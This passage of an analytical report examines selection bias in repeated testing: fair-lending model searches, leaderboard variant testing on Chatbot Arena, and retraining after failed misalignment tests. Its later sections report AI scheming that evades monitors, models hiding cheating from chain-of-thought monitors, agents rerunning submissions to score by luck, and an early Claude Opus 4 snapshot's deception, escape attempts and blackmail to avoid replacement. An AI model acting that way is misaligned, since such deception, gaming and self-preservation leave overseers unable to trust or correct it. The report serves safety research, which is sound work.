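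Hays and colleagues estimate that each of these small models costs about $0.00004 to train, so 2,000 would cost less than ten cents. Commercial credit models use far more data and cost more to train, but more data should also make the runs more alike, leaving less to gain from searching. Trying more seeds also adds to the privacy loss if the lender trains with DP-SGD.

### The certificate does not cover the selected model's gap

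The stopping rule certifies only that another run is unlikely to help much. The selected model's gap may still be large, and the measured gap may be incorrect.

Suppose every model a lender can train approves 50% of one group and 40% of another, and the lender measures each model on a separate sample of 500 people per group. The measured gaps will have a standard deviation of about 3 points, so the smallest of 60 measured gaps will typically be just under 3 points. The bound on the expected gain from another run is then about 0.3 points, which is valid because the true gain is zero. But if the lender reported the selected model's measured gap, it would report less than 3 points when the true gap is 10.

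The certificate also covers only one way of training. Hays and colleagues repeated their experiment with Fairlearn, a toolkit that limits the gap during training, and the whole range of gaps moved lower. A firm could therefore have good evidence that new seeds won't help, even though a different training method would. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) likewise finds that the fairest of a set of about equally accurate models is much fairer than one picked at random, although the set includes models that ordinary training might never produce.

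### How much of the improvement holds up on new data

Laufer and colleagues tested whether searching for a less discriminatory model reduces disparity on data not used in the search. They split each dataset into training, evaluation and test data, and trained 10,000 models for each method. They then drew up to 100 of these models at random, chose the one with the smallest gap between men and women on the evaluation data, and measured its gap on the test data. They repeated the draw 2,000 times and compared the chosen model with the average of the models drawn.

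Two of the searches changed only the random seed, and the others trained each model on a new random sample of the training data. Adult is a set of 32,561 census records, and German Credit covers 1,000 loan applicants. The last column shows how often the winner on the evaluation data also had the smallest gap on the test data:

| Dataset | Model | What changed | Change in gap on test data | Winner also best on test data |
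|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Decision tree | Training sample | −4.53 points | 73% |
| Adult | Logistic regression | Training sample | −1.70 points | 64% |
| Adult | Random forest | Training sample | −0.96 points | 37% |
| Adult | Random forest | Seed only | −0.58 points | 30% |
| German Credit | Decision tree | Training sample | −0.19 points | 1.1% |
| German Credit | Logistic regression | Training sample | −1.36 points | 1.8% |
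| German Credit | Random forest | Training sample | −0.61 points | 1.3% |
| German Credit | Random forest | Seed only | +0.15 points | 0.4% |

All four reductions on Adult were statistically significant, so at least part of the apparent gain was real. The published results don't compare these reductions with those measured on the evaluation data, so it's unclear how much of the apparent gain was real. None of the changes on German Credit was significant, and the searches there found the best of 100 models about as often as picking at random would, which is 1% of the time. The dataset is small and the gaps were small to begin with, so the differences between models that the search relied on were mostly measurement error.

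Changing only the seed gave the smallest reduction in the gap on Adult, but slightly improved performance. Logistic regression performed significantly worse after the search, which considered only the gap. To find an alternative that would qualify under the law, the search would have needed to require a minimum accuracy.

Even on Adult, the seed search 70% of the time passed over a model that did better on the test data. Some scholars have suggested penalizing firms that considered and rejected a less discriminatory model. Laufer and colleagues argue against this, because a firm searching in good faith will often reject a model that later turns out to have a smaller gap.

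### D-hacking

In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) warn that people searching for a fair model can end up selecting one that looks fair only on the data used to test it. The name, short for discrimination-hacking, comes from p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. The term covers honest mistakes as well as deliberate manipulation.

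In their first experiment, they used Fairlearn to train four types of model on Boston mortgage data, with ten random splits into training and test data. Logistic regression had an average gender gap of 20%, about twice that of the other types. But on its best split its gap was 6.7%, smaller than that of any other type on the same split. A lender that reported only this split could present logistic regression as the fairest type, although it was the least fair on average.

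The experiment has no third dataset, so it can't distinguish a lucky test set from a training set that produced a fairer model. Laufer and colleagues can tell the two apart because they used separate test data, and their results on Adult show that a search can find models that are actually fairer. Black, Gillis and Hall don't oppose such searches, but they want firms to check fairness the same way they check accuracy, keep a record of every analysis, and commit to a testing plan in advance.

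A plaintiff's proposed alternative model can also be overfit. Laufer and colleagues describe an absurd rule that approves exactly the people in the firm's development data who repaid their loans, and then approves every later applicant. The rule has perfect accuracy on the development data and no gap in approval rates between groups of later applicants, but no lender could use it. They conclude that a court should ask how an alternative model can reasonably be expected to perform on new people.

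The firm can use the same remedy that works for safety tests, choosing the model on one set of data and measuring it once on another. This takes a lot of data. If a lender approves about half of one group and 40% of the other, measuring the gap to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 9,400 people, split equally between the groups. The German Credit dataset has only about a tenth that many.

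Testing a model on fresh data from the same source does not show how its gap will change when the applicants change. In a second experiment, Black, Gillis and Hall trained and tested models on mortgage data from Boston's Suffolk County, then applied them to a more rural area nearby. The gap for logistic regression rose from 8.7% to 30.6%. A random forest had the smallest gap in Suffolk County, but its gap rose from 1.0% to 5.9%, while another type of model's gap rose only from 1.1% to 2.7%. A lender expanding into the second area would need test data from there to know which model to choose.

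## Submitting many model variants to a public leaderboard

A developer that tests many versions of a language model on a public leaderboard and publishes only the highest score will usually report a score that is too high, just as a lender that picks the smallest of 60 measured gaps will usually report a gap that is too small. The best-documented case involves Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a website where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for the better one.

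### How votes become a rating

According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor writes a prompt and the platform picks two anonymous models to answer it. The visitor votes for one answer, declares a tie or marks both as bad, and only then learns the models' names.

Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rank players from their results against each other. It gives each model i a strength β_i and assumes that i beats j with probability

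1 / (1 + e^(β_j − β_i)).

Arena finds the model strengths that best fit all the votes, then converts them to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of its votes against the weaker model, and one with a 10-point lead should win 51.4%.

The resulting score estimates the model's true score, the value it would settle at with unlimited votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) puts the standard error at about 347/√n points after n votes against equally strong opponents. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

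Arena also publishes a confidence interval for each score. A 95% interval should miss the true score for only about one model in 20, but this per-run guarantee assumes that the developer submits one model and publishes whatever score it gets.

### Private testing before Llama 4

Singh and colleagues found that some developers tested many anonymous models on the site before a release and published the score of only one. Between January and March 2025, the researchers collected 5,864 comparisons from the site and prompted the anonymous models to identify themselves. Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard, led the research.

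*The Leaderboard Illusion* attributed 27 private models on the main leaderboard to Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models. Google had ten, Amazon had seven, and academic labs had none. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that accept images, bringing its total to 43. These counts are approximate because a model can misidentify its developer, and 14 other models never revealed theirs. According to the version of the paper published at the NeurIPS conference, Meta then made one model public, in second place.

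The researchers couldn't see the private models' scores, so nobody outside Meta and Arena can tell how much the choice among 27 variants raised the published score. To estimate the possible effect, they simulated a family of models with an average true score of 1200. Testing 20 variants and keeping the best raised the expected score by about 50 points. (A summary elsewhere in the paper gives about 100 points for only ten variants, which doesn't match this result.)

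### Better models and luckier measurements

The best of several variants may score higher because it is a better model, which benefits anyone who uses it, or because it got a lucky set of votes.

Suppose a developer submits ten equally strong variants whose measurement errors are independent and normally distributed. The highest of the ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard errors above the true score, which is 9.8 points with 3,000 votes per variant. The excess grows slowly with the number of variants, to 2.0 standard errors for 27 and 2.25 for 50. A developer that repeats a safety evaluation and reports only the best result introduces the same bias.

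The published confidence interval also becomes less reliable. For a single model, a 95% interval lies entirely above the true score 2.5% of the time. With ten equally strong variants, the winner's interval does so 22% of the time, and with 27 variants about half the time.

Now let the variants differ, with true scores that follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. If e is the standard error of each measurement, the expected lead of the best of ten over the family average is

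1.54 · √(s² + e²).

A share s²/(s² + e²) of this lead is real, and the rest is luck. The table shows the split for ten variants with 3,000 votes each:

| Standard deviation of true scores | Expected lead of the highest score | Real gain | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 9.8 | 0 | 9.8 |
| 6.3 points | 13.8 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 10 points | 18.2 | 13.0 | 5.2 |
| 20 points | 32.3 | 29.3 | 3.0 |

When the variants differ more in strength, the highest score exceeds the family average by more but overstates the winning model's strength by less. A large gain in a simulation like Singh and colleagues' is therefore not evidence of a large measurement error.

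### Submitting the same model twice

Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the real leaderboard. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, one of Cohere's models, without telling Arena that they were the same. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

The published intervals extended about 21 points on either side of each score. If these are 95% intervals, the standard error was about 11 points, and the scores of two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. The result is therefore expected under the rating method. It shows that a developer can gain several places by luck, but it isn't evidence that the scores were wrong.

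They then submitted two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in internal tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models ranked between them. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so the higher-scoring version was probably better at winning votes. However, the paper describes these scores as the extreme ends of what the two versions obtained, so the comparison may involve some selection.

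### The operators' reply and the researchers' answer

In its reply, Arena pointed out that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals. It also rejected the claim of preferential treatment, saying that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine since January 2025.

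The main disagreement was about the size of the bias. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators responded to an earlier version of the simulation, which they describe as showing a 100-point gain from 20 variants. They objected that the result depended entirely on how much the researchers assumed scores would vary, and that it mixed real differences between models with measurement error. They argued that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. Using real Arena data, they simulated identical variants and found a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

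In their May 2025 revision, Singh and colleagues calculate a bias of 17.7 points for 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, and agree that it disappears as votes accumulate. But they consider identical variants unrealistic. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, they estimate a bias of about 56 points, most of which would remain however many people voted.

Both of their figures are somewhat too high because their formula, √(2 ln N) standard deviations for N variants, overstates the expected maximum. The exact values are about 14 and 47 points. More importantly, about 43 of the 47 points are a real difference between the winner and the average variant rather than measurement error, so collecting more votes would not remove them.

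The operators are therefore right about the size of the error in the winner's score. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) estimates a similar gain of about 10 points when humans vote and each model has 3,464 votes, the median when a model joins the leaderboard. The estimate rises to 41 points when a single AI judge replaces the human voters, because extra votes don't average out the judge's quirks.

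Even so, 10 points can move a model several places. New votes remove the error only if people keep voting on the model. If Arena pools 3,000 lucky votes with 3,000 new ones, half of the error remains. Singh and colleagues found that by spring 2025 Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models, so new votes could do little to correct those models' scores.

Their complaint about fairness also doesn't depend on measurement error. Suppose one developer's models average 1200 with a standard deviation of 20, and another's average 1220. If the first developer tests ten variants and the second submits a single typical model, the first will on average release the stronger model, with a true score of about 1229. The leaderboard would rank the two released models correctly, but it would mislead a reader who used it to compare the developers' methods. If only some developers know that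 they can test privately, those developers have an unearned advantage.

### A real gain in votes may not be a better model

A variant can win more votes on Arena without being better at anything else. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on three mixtures of data. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain on the leaderboard.

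Llama 4 raised a more basic problem, because the model on the leaderboard was not the one Meta had released for download. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was customized for human preferences. According to The Decoder, the ordinary version did much worse when it was added to the leaderboard. Collecting more votes on the customized version would not have corrected this, because they would only have made that version's score more precise.

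### The rules in 2026

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every variant's score, with no option to withdraw it, and to limit how many variants each developer could test at once, for example to three. Arena has adopted neither proposal. Its April 30, 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, lets developers test several variants of an unreleased model if capacity allows. Each variant gets its own anonymous label and stays in testing until it has enough votes for a stable rating (at least 1,000) or the developer withdraws it. Arena shares the results privately and removes the model. A newer version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules.

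The rules are stricter for public models. Once Arena starts testing one, nobody can stop the test, and Arena publishes the score at the end. A developer may launch a model on Arena up to two weeks before its general release, but must confirm in writing that it is identical to the version being released. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the released version.

Arena's main response to selection bias is to label some scores "preliminary." Since September 18, 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the label has applied to any model tested anonymously before release, until the model collects enough fresh votes. In its reply to the paper, Arena had planned to use the label only when a developer tested more than ten models in parallel, and to require 2,000 fresh votes. The current rule covers any number of variants but has no stated vote threshold.

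Readers can see from the label that the score may change, but not how many variants the developer tried. Arena could remove the bias by calculating the score only from votes cast after the developer had chosen the model, just as a lender can measure its chosen model once on new data. Arena can already restrict votes by date, as it did in July 2026 when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onward. However, the score would be less precise at launch, when public interest is greatest.

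Arena now also gives each model a range of possible ranks. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own. The range discourages readers from taking small differences too seriously, but the intervals don't account for private selection, so the whole range can be too favourable for a variant that was chosen because it got a lucky score.

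### Leaderboards with fixed questions

The top score on a leaderboard is inflated even when every developer submits only one model, because it is the highest of many noisy scores. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this effect in *SOTA or Luck?* for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. They repeatedly drew a random sample of 268 tasks, ranked the 173 models on that sample, and measured how far the winner's score exceeded its score on all 500. After adjusting for the smaller sample, they estimated that the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. Seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than that.

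They checked the method on 14 benchmarks by ranking models on half of the tasks and scoring them again on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. However, it uses only the models on the leaderboard, so it can't correct for variants that a developer tested but never published.

In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate how many hidden variants a published lead could withstand. The number depends on how similar the variants are. Models fine-tuned from the same base tend to get the same questions right, so their scores are correlated and luck inflates the top score less. In their examples, 27 related variants require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. On Arena, the errors are probably closer to independent, because each variant answers different prompts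 from different people.

Yang and Chen also examined 394 leads of one model over the next on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their average accuracy on six tests. They found that 391 of the leads were too small to be statistically significant even if the developer had tried only one model. One of the other three leads would no longer be significant if the developer had tried as few as three models.

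## Discarding models that fail a misalignment test and training again

A developer that tops a leaderboard with a lucky variant ends up with a slightly overrated model. Luck can do more harm when the test is meant to catch misaligned models, which pursue something other than what their developers intended. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) describes two ways a model can be misaligned. The training objective may fail to capture what the developer wants (outer misalignment), or the trained model may fall short of the objective even if the objective is right (inner misalignment).

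When a model fails a misalignment test, the developer can train it to pass, or discard it and train a new one. In 2025 Matt MacDermott used a thought experiment to argue that these two responses have very different results. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 review of the debate, summarizes the experiment. A developer has a list of training ideas, and an idea drawn from it produces a misaligned model 90% of the time. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. But a small change to the weights of a misaligned model that fails the test would be enough to make it pass.

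Suppose the developer adds a penalty to the training objective for failing the test. Training can then avoid the penalty by making those small changes, so misaligned models pass too. Passing is no longer evidence of alignment, and the chance that the model is aligned stays at about 10%.

Now suppose the developer saves the test for the end of training, discards any model that fails, and starts again with another idea from the list. Out of 100 models, ten are aligned, and nine of those pass. Nine of the 90 misaligned models also pass, so half of the 18 passing models are aligned.

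The 50% follows from the assumptions by arithmetic, but the 10% is a guess about how training would turn out, because the penalty might also make some models more aligned.

### How often the procedure ships a misaligned model

As with other tests that a developer can repeat by retraining, the 50% doesn't give the chance that the procedure ships a misaligned model. That chance is 9% for a single try, and it grows with the number of tries:

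| Maximum number of tries | Ships a misaligned model | Ships an aligned model | Ships nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 82% |
| 5 | 31% | 31% | 37% |
| 10 | 43% | 43% | 14% |
| No limit | 50% | 50% | 0% |

In every row, half of the models that ship are aligned.

A regulator deciding whether a developer may retrain after a failure therefore needs the figures in the table, while a developer deciding whether to deploy a passing model needs the 50% chance that it is misaligned. That chance is the same whether the model passed on the first try or a later one. If it is too high to accept, even a model that passes on the first try is too risky to deploy. Otherwise, the only reason to stop after a failed test is the cost of another run.

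Whether retrying is dangerous also depends on what the developer would do otherwise. If the developer would deploy the first model without a test, the risk would be 90%, so even unlimited retrying is a large improvement. If the developer would keep using an older system known to be safe, every extra try adds risk.

### Less favourable numbers

The effect of the test is easiest to calculate with odds. By Bayes' rule,

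odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × Pr(pass | aligned) / Pr(pass | misaligned).

In the thought experiment, the odds that a model is aligned are 1:9 before the test. An aligned model is nine times as likely to pass as a misaligned one, so the odds after a pass are even. If 1% of ideas work and aligned models are twice as likely to pass, a pass raises the odds from 1:99 to 2:99, and a developer who retried without limit would ship a misaligned model about 98% of the time.

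A developer can't easily tell which of these situations applies. In the original example, 18% of all models pass, but the same share would pass if every model were misaligned and the test missed 18% of them. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs to know how often misaligned models pass, and can measure that only on models already known to be misaligned. A developer can build such models on purpose, but they may be easier to catch than models that become misaligned by accident.

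### Ideas that fail together

The table assumes that each idea independently has a 10% chance of working. The ideas are unlikely to be independent, because many come from the same researchers and they often rely on the same assumptions about how models learn. Alignment may be fairly easy and many of the ideas work, or it may be hard and almost none do.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that half of the ideas work and an 80% chance that none do. A randomly chosen idea still works 10% of the time overall, and a model that passes on the first try still has a 50% chance of being aligned. After that the two cases differ:

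| Try on which a model first passes | Chance it is aligned, independent ideas | Chance it is aligned, ideas that fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 37% |
| 5 | 50% | 10% |
| 10 | 50% | 0.6% |

Each failed test is evidence that none of the ideas work. By the tenth try, a model that passes is almost certainly misaligned. With no limit on tries, the developer eventually ships a model, and 82% of the time it is misaligned.

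The number of discarded models therefore matters unless ideas are independent, in which case someone evaluating the released model can ignore the earlier failures. If ideas tend to fail together, a model that passed after nine failures deserves much less trust than one that passed immediately, even with identical test results. Limiting the number of tries also helps in that case. With at most five tries, 33% of shipped models are aligned, compared with 18% when there is no limit.

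A developer can also learn from failures instead of just drawing another idea. Suppose that each idea produces either only aligned models or only misaligned ones, and that the test's errors are independent across runs. The developer could run each idea three times and keep it only if all three models pass. Each pass multiplies the odds that the idea produces aligned models by nine, so three passes raise them from 1:9 to 81:1, a probability of about 99%. This takes many more runs but gives much better odds than accepting the first model that passes.

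### Test errors that repeat

Three passes are only that strong as evidence if the test's mistakes are unrelated. Suppose instead that one in ten misaligned models has a flaw the test can never detect, and the test catches all the others. Out of 100 models, ten are aligned, 81 are detectably misaligned and nine are undetectably misaligned. If every run is an independent draw, discarding and retraining gives the same results as before, with a 9% chance of shipping a misaligned model on one try and a 50% chance with no limit on tries.

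If a second test is just as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes, a model that passes both has a 90% chance of being aligned. But if the second test has the same blind spot as the first, the misaligned models that passed the first test also pass the second, and the chance stays near 50%.

Discarding the detectable models also changes which kind of misaligned model the developer is likely to end up with. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* separates models into aligned ones, "weak schemers" that a monitor can catch and "strong schemers" that evade it. A scheming model is one that deceives its developers about its aims. If a developer removes all weak schemers and does nothing else, the chance of getting a strong schemer becomes

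Pr(strong) / (Pr(aligned) + Pr(strong)).

With the numbers above, and if all aligned models pass, this is 9/19, or about 47%. Discarding and retraining lowers the chance of ending up with any misaligned model from 90% to 47%, but raises the chance of ending up with one that the monitor can't catch from 9% to 47%. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* derives the formula for training against a monitor. A commenter on the post points out that restarting training whenever the monitor finds scheming gives the same result if the new runs are independent.

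Whether discarding a weak schemer and training again reduces risk depends on how well the developer could manage it. If the monitor would reliably stop it from doing damage in deployment, replacing it with a model that might be a strong schemer could increase the risk.

Experimental evidence suggests that some flaws consistently get past standard tests. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that become broadly misaligned after training on narrow examples of bad behaviour, such as computer code with hidden security flaws. When harmless conversations are mixed into the training data, these models can pass standard tests and still be misaligned on other prompts. GPT-4o trained on a mixture containing 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers to a standard set of questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when the researchers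 added an instruction to format the answer like a piece of code. These rates are averages over three runs with different seeds. A developer who retrained on the same mixture with a new seed would probably get another model that passed the standard test and had the same flaw.

Further training on harmless conversations reduced the flaw but didn't quite remove it. After the model had trained on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 harmless examples, the rate was 0.41% with the coding instruction, about ten times the rate without it.

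Hidden flaws can also vary from run to run. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained ten models on data that included answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, and used a special instruction during training to keep the models from adopting that persona in general. In nine of the ten, the persona almost disappeared when the researchers tested the models without an instruction. When they told the models to be funny while roleplaying, some of the nine never claimed to be Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time. A developer who tested the models only without an instruction could not have known which of these runs to keep.

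### When it is better to train on the test

Developers still need not keep every test out of training. Neel Nanda argues, in a passage quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, that all training optimizes some proxy. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for the behaviour the developer wants, such as human ratings of a model's answers. A developer who refused to train on any proxy for good behaviour would have no way to teach that behaviour.

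The formula for the odds shows what is at stake. Training on a test can increase the share of models that are aligned, which improves the odds before the test. It can also make misaligned models better at passing, which reduces how much a pass is worth. The result depends on the product of the two:

| What the developer does | Share aligned before the test | How many times likelier aligned models are to pass | Share aligned after a pass |
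|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the test back | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| Trains on it, with a large benefit | 50% | 2 | 67% |
| Trains on it, with a small benefit | 20% | 2 | 33% |
| Trains on it, with no benefit | 10% | 1 | 10% |

The last row is MacDermott's case. In the second row, training on the test makes it much less informative but still gives the developer a better chance of an aligned model than holding the test back.

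With three tries, the developer in the thought experiment has a 55% chance of ending up with no passing model. If training runs are so expensive that the developer will deploy the first model regardless of the result, holding the test back from training achieves nothing, and only the share of aligned models before testing matters. Training on the test early, while the model is still too weak to evade it, might also shape the model's values lastingly. Later in training, a capable misaligned model might pass the same test by pretending to be aligned.

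*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* turns part of this trade-off into a rule. Let R be the factor by which training multiplies the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers. If R is 1, training removes weak schemers and leaves that ratio as it was. Training against the monitor avoids increasing the chance of a strong schemer only if

R ≥ 1 + Pr(weak) / Pr(aligned).

In the post's example, the monitor catches 60% of a developer's models scheming, and at least 30% are aligned. R must then be at least 3. The post recommends against training because there is little evidence that the benefit would be that large. With the 81 detectable and ten aligned models in the earlier example, R would have to be 9.1. The more often the monitor catches a developer's models scheming, the more cautious the developer should be about training against it.

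This rule assumes that the alternative to training is to leave weak schemers as they are, for example by using them under close monitoring. It is too strict for a developer who would otherwise discard them and retrain until a model passes. Discarding and retraining also removes the weak schemers but doesn't improve the ratio, so it is equivalent to R = 1. Training against the monitor therefore gives better odds than discarding whenever R is above 1, although the developer can no longer rely on the monitor to check the result.

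Developers can train on some of their tests and keep the others for evaluation. This works best when the tests' errors are unrelated. Nanda suggests that a developer could train against one fixed probe and then build a fresh one to evaluate the finished model. A probe is a simple classifier for detecting signs of deception in a model's internal activity. Nanda is more worried about updating the probe throughout training, because the model might then learn internal patterns that no probe can read.

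### Experiments that trained on a test

The best evidence from a commercial developer is in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which reports experiments mainly on older versions of Anthropic's model Claude. The test placed the model in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time on average.

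Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar situations reduced the rate only to 15%. Training on responses that also explained the ethical reasons for the decision reduced it to about 3%, and a larger dataset of this kind, with 85 million tokens, reduced it to about 1%.

These improvements did not carry over to a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on similar situations, almost never chose blackmail in the test. But it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training data.

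In another dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the model for advice, so the model does not face the dilemma itself. Training on only 3 million tokens of this data reduced misbehaviour on the original test by as much as the 85-million-token dataset had, and the model also did better on the separate audit. Because the training data was so different from the test, a good test result was stronger evidence that the model had improved in general.

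The experiment partly supports MacDermott's argument. After training on cases like those in the test, a low score was much weaker evidence of alignment than before. But Kutasov and colleagues did not compare this training with discarding models and retraining, and they could not count how many models were truly aligned. They also tried many versions of their datasets and compared them using the same few tests, which is a form of selection. The audit is stronger evidence than the original test, but it also covers only a limited set of behaviours.

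Other experiments show that training against a detector can produce either honesty or evasion. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes work in which the research organization FAR rewarded models for lying unless a lie detector caught them. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, the models learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. When it caught more than about 80%, they became mostly honest and lied less than 25% of the time. Weaker detectors also led to honesty if the training method kept the model close to an honest starting point.

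In a thought experiment, MacDermott assumes a test that catches 90% of misaligned models but is easy to evade. FAR's results suggest that accurate detectors may be harder to evade than this. The comparison is loose because FAR's percentages refer to individual lies and MacDermott's to whole models.

The outcome also depends on what the detector can see. In an OpenAI experiment, a monitor read a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) and penalized signs that the model was planning to cheat on coding tasks. The model learned to cheat without revealing it in the reasoning. Josh Levy pointed out that the monitor could not see the model's actions, so hiding the plan may have been easier than solving the task honestly. If the monitor had seen the actions too, honest work might have been the easier option.

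Holding a detector out of training doesn't guarantee that it will keep working. *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* describes experiments at Aether Research with a small language model that could earn a high reward on coding problems by cheating. The researchers penalized the model whenever one detector flagged its work as suspicious, then measured how well other detectors could still separate cheating from honest work. Some of the others got worse, even when they worked in a completely different way from the one used in training. Training against a probe weakened detectors that used a language model to read the output, but training against a strong language-model detector tended to make the others slightly better.

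In one run, the researchers trained against a weak detector and held back a strong one. At the start, the strong detector rated a random example of cheating as more suspicious than a random honest solution 99.6% of the time. By the end, it did so only 81% of the time, and most of the other detectors were no better than chance. The experiments used one model, one kind of task and few runs, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But they show that a held-out test's error rates can change during training, so a developer who measured a 10% error rate before training can't assume that it still holds afterwards.

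Sometimes a held-out detector gave the cheating lower suspicion scores than before, but the scores still distinguished it from honest work. A developer using a passing score fixed before training would then miss the cheating, but could still catch it by setting a new passing score afterwards. This requires reliably labelled examples of cheating and honest work from the trained model.

### Choosing training methods by their test scores

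Most developers would look at which ideas scored well and try similar ones, rather than draw ideas at random until one passed. The test then influences the training without being part of the training objective. This is somewhere between MacDermott's two strategies, and the 50% figure no longer follows from the arithmetic.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested an intensive version of this process. AI agents proposed training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery, in small language models. The agents saw each method's scores on three to five benchmarks and used them to design the next method. They never saw the benchmark questions, and another AI system checked their code for attempts to train on benchmark data.

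The improvements were at least partly real. For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents did not know about. Methods chosen from the top scorers also reduced misbehaviour in nearly all of a separate set of audits, in which an AI auditor conversed with the model. However, when the agents used only one benchmark to guide the search, the improvement did not generalize. Using several tests made it harder to score well by exploiting the weaknesses of any one.

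The highest scores were still too high because, as Chen and colleagues note, each winner was the best of about 150 methods, so its score partly reflects luck. Of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, 39 involved cheating, and in 26 of those the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score better by chance. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its kind of misbehaviour, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well.

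These results are encouraging about selection, but they concern small models with known kinds of misbehaviour. They don't show what would happen if a search through 150 methods produced a misaligned model that could hide its misalignment. Such a model could score well on every benchmark and on the held-out test.

A developer can also use a test in training without meaning to. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that accidentally applying training pressure to behaviour a developer meant to hold out can make its evaluations badly misleading. Checking a held-out test several times during training might reveal that it has started to fail. But if the developer stops or changes a run whenever the result looks bad, it is partly using the test to choose the model, so a good final result is weaker evidence that the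 model is aligned.

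## Repeated safety evaluation before release at AI developers

In MacDermott's thought experiment, a developer whose model fails a test either trains against the test or discards the model and starts again. A developer can also keep the partly trained model, change the rest of its training, and test the next version. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025.

### The early version of Claude Opus 4

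According to its *System Card* (2025), Anthropic tested several snapshots of the model saved at different points in training. These included versions with broad safety training, versions without it, and the final release candidate. The company generally repeated its tests for dangerous capabilities on every snapshot, and it tested for misalignment throughout fine-tuning.

Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, to test an early snapshot for sabotage and deception. Apollo found that this snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. In some tests the model tried to write self-propagating worms, fabricate legal documents or leave hidden notes for future copies of itself, although Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice. Apollo advised against deploying the snapshot, even inside Anthropic.

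Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in its own tests. The most concerning problem was that early versions followed harmful instructions in the system prompt, the text that an app's developer places before a conversation. While investigating, Anthropic found it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It didn't think this was the only cause, and fixing the problem took several kinds of changes to training.

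| Problem in early versions | What Anthropic did | Released model |
|---|---|---|
| Followed harmful system prompts | Restored the missing dataset and made other changes to training | Very rarely does so |
| Repeated invented details from a published experiment on deceptive AI | Trained on the experiment's prompts, with answers based on an older model's behaviour | Largely stopped, but not completely |
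| Continued harmful answers that a user had started for it | Added targeted training | Slightly worse than earlier models |
| Continued an escape from Anthropic's servers that it believed was under way | Added targeted training very late | Largely unchanged |
| Schemed in Apollo's tests | Attributed most of this to the first problem | No results on the same tests |

Anthropic therefore released the model with some known problems. In one fictional scenario that left the model no other way to avoid replacement, the released version attempted blackmail in 84% of runs. Anthropic considered such behaviour hard to elicit outside extreme situations and expected its security to stop an actual escape. It based the release decision on an overall judgement. The earlier formulas for retrying a test assume a fixed passing score, so they don't give an error rate for this decision.

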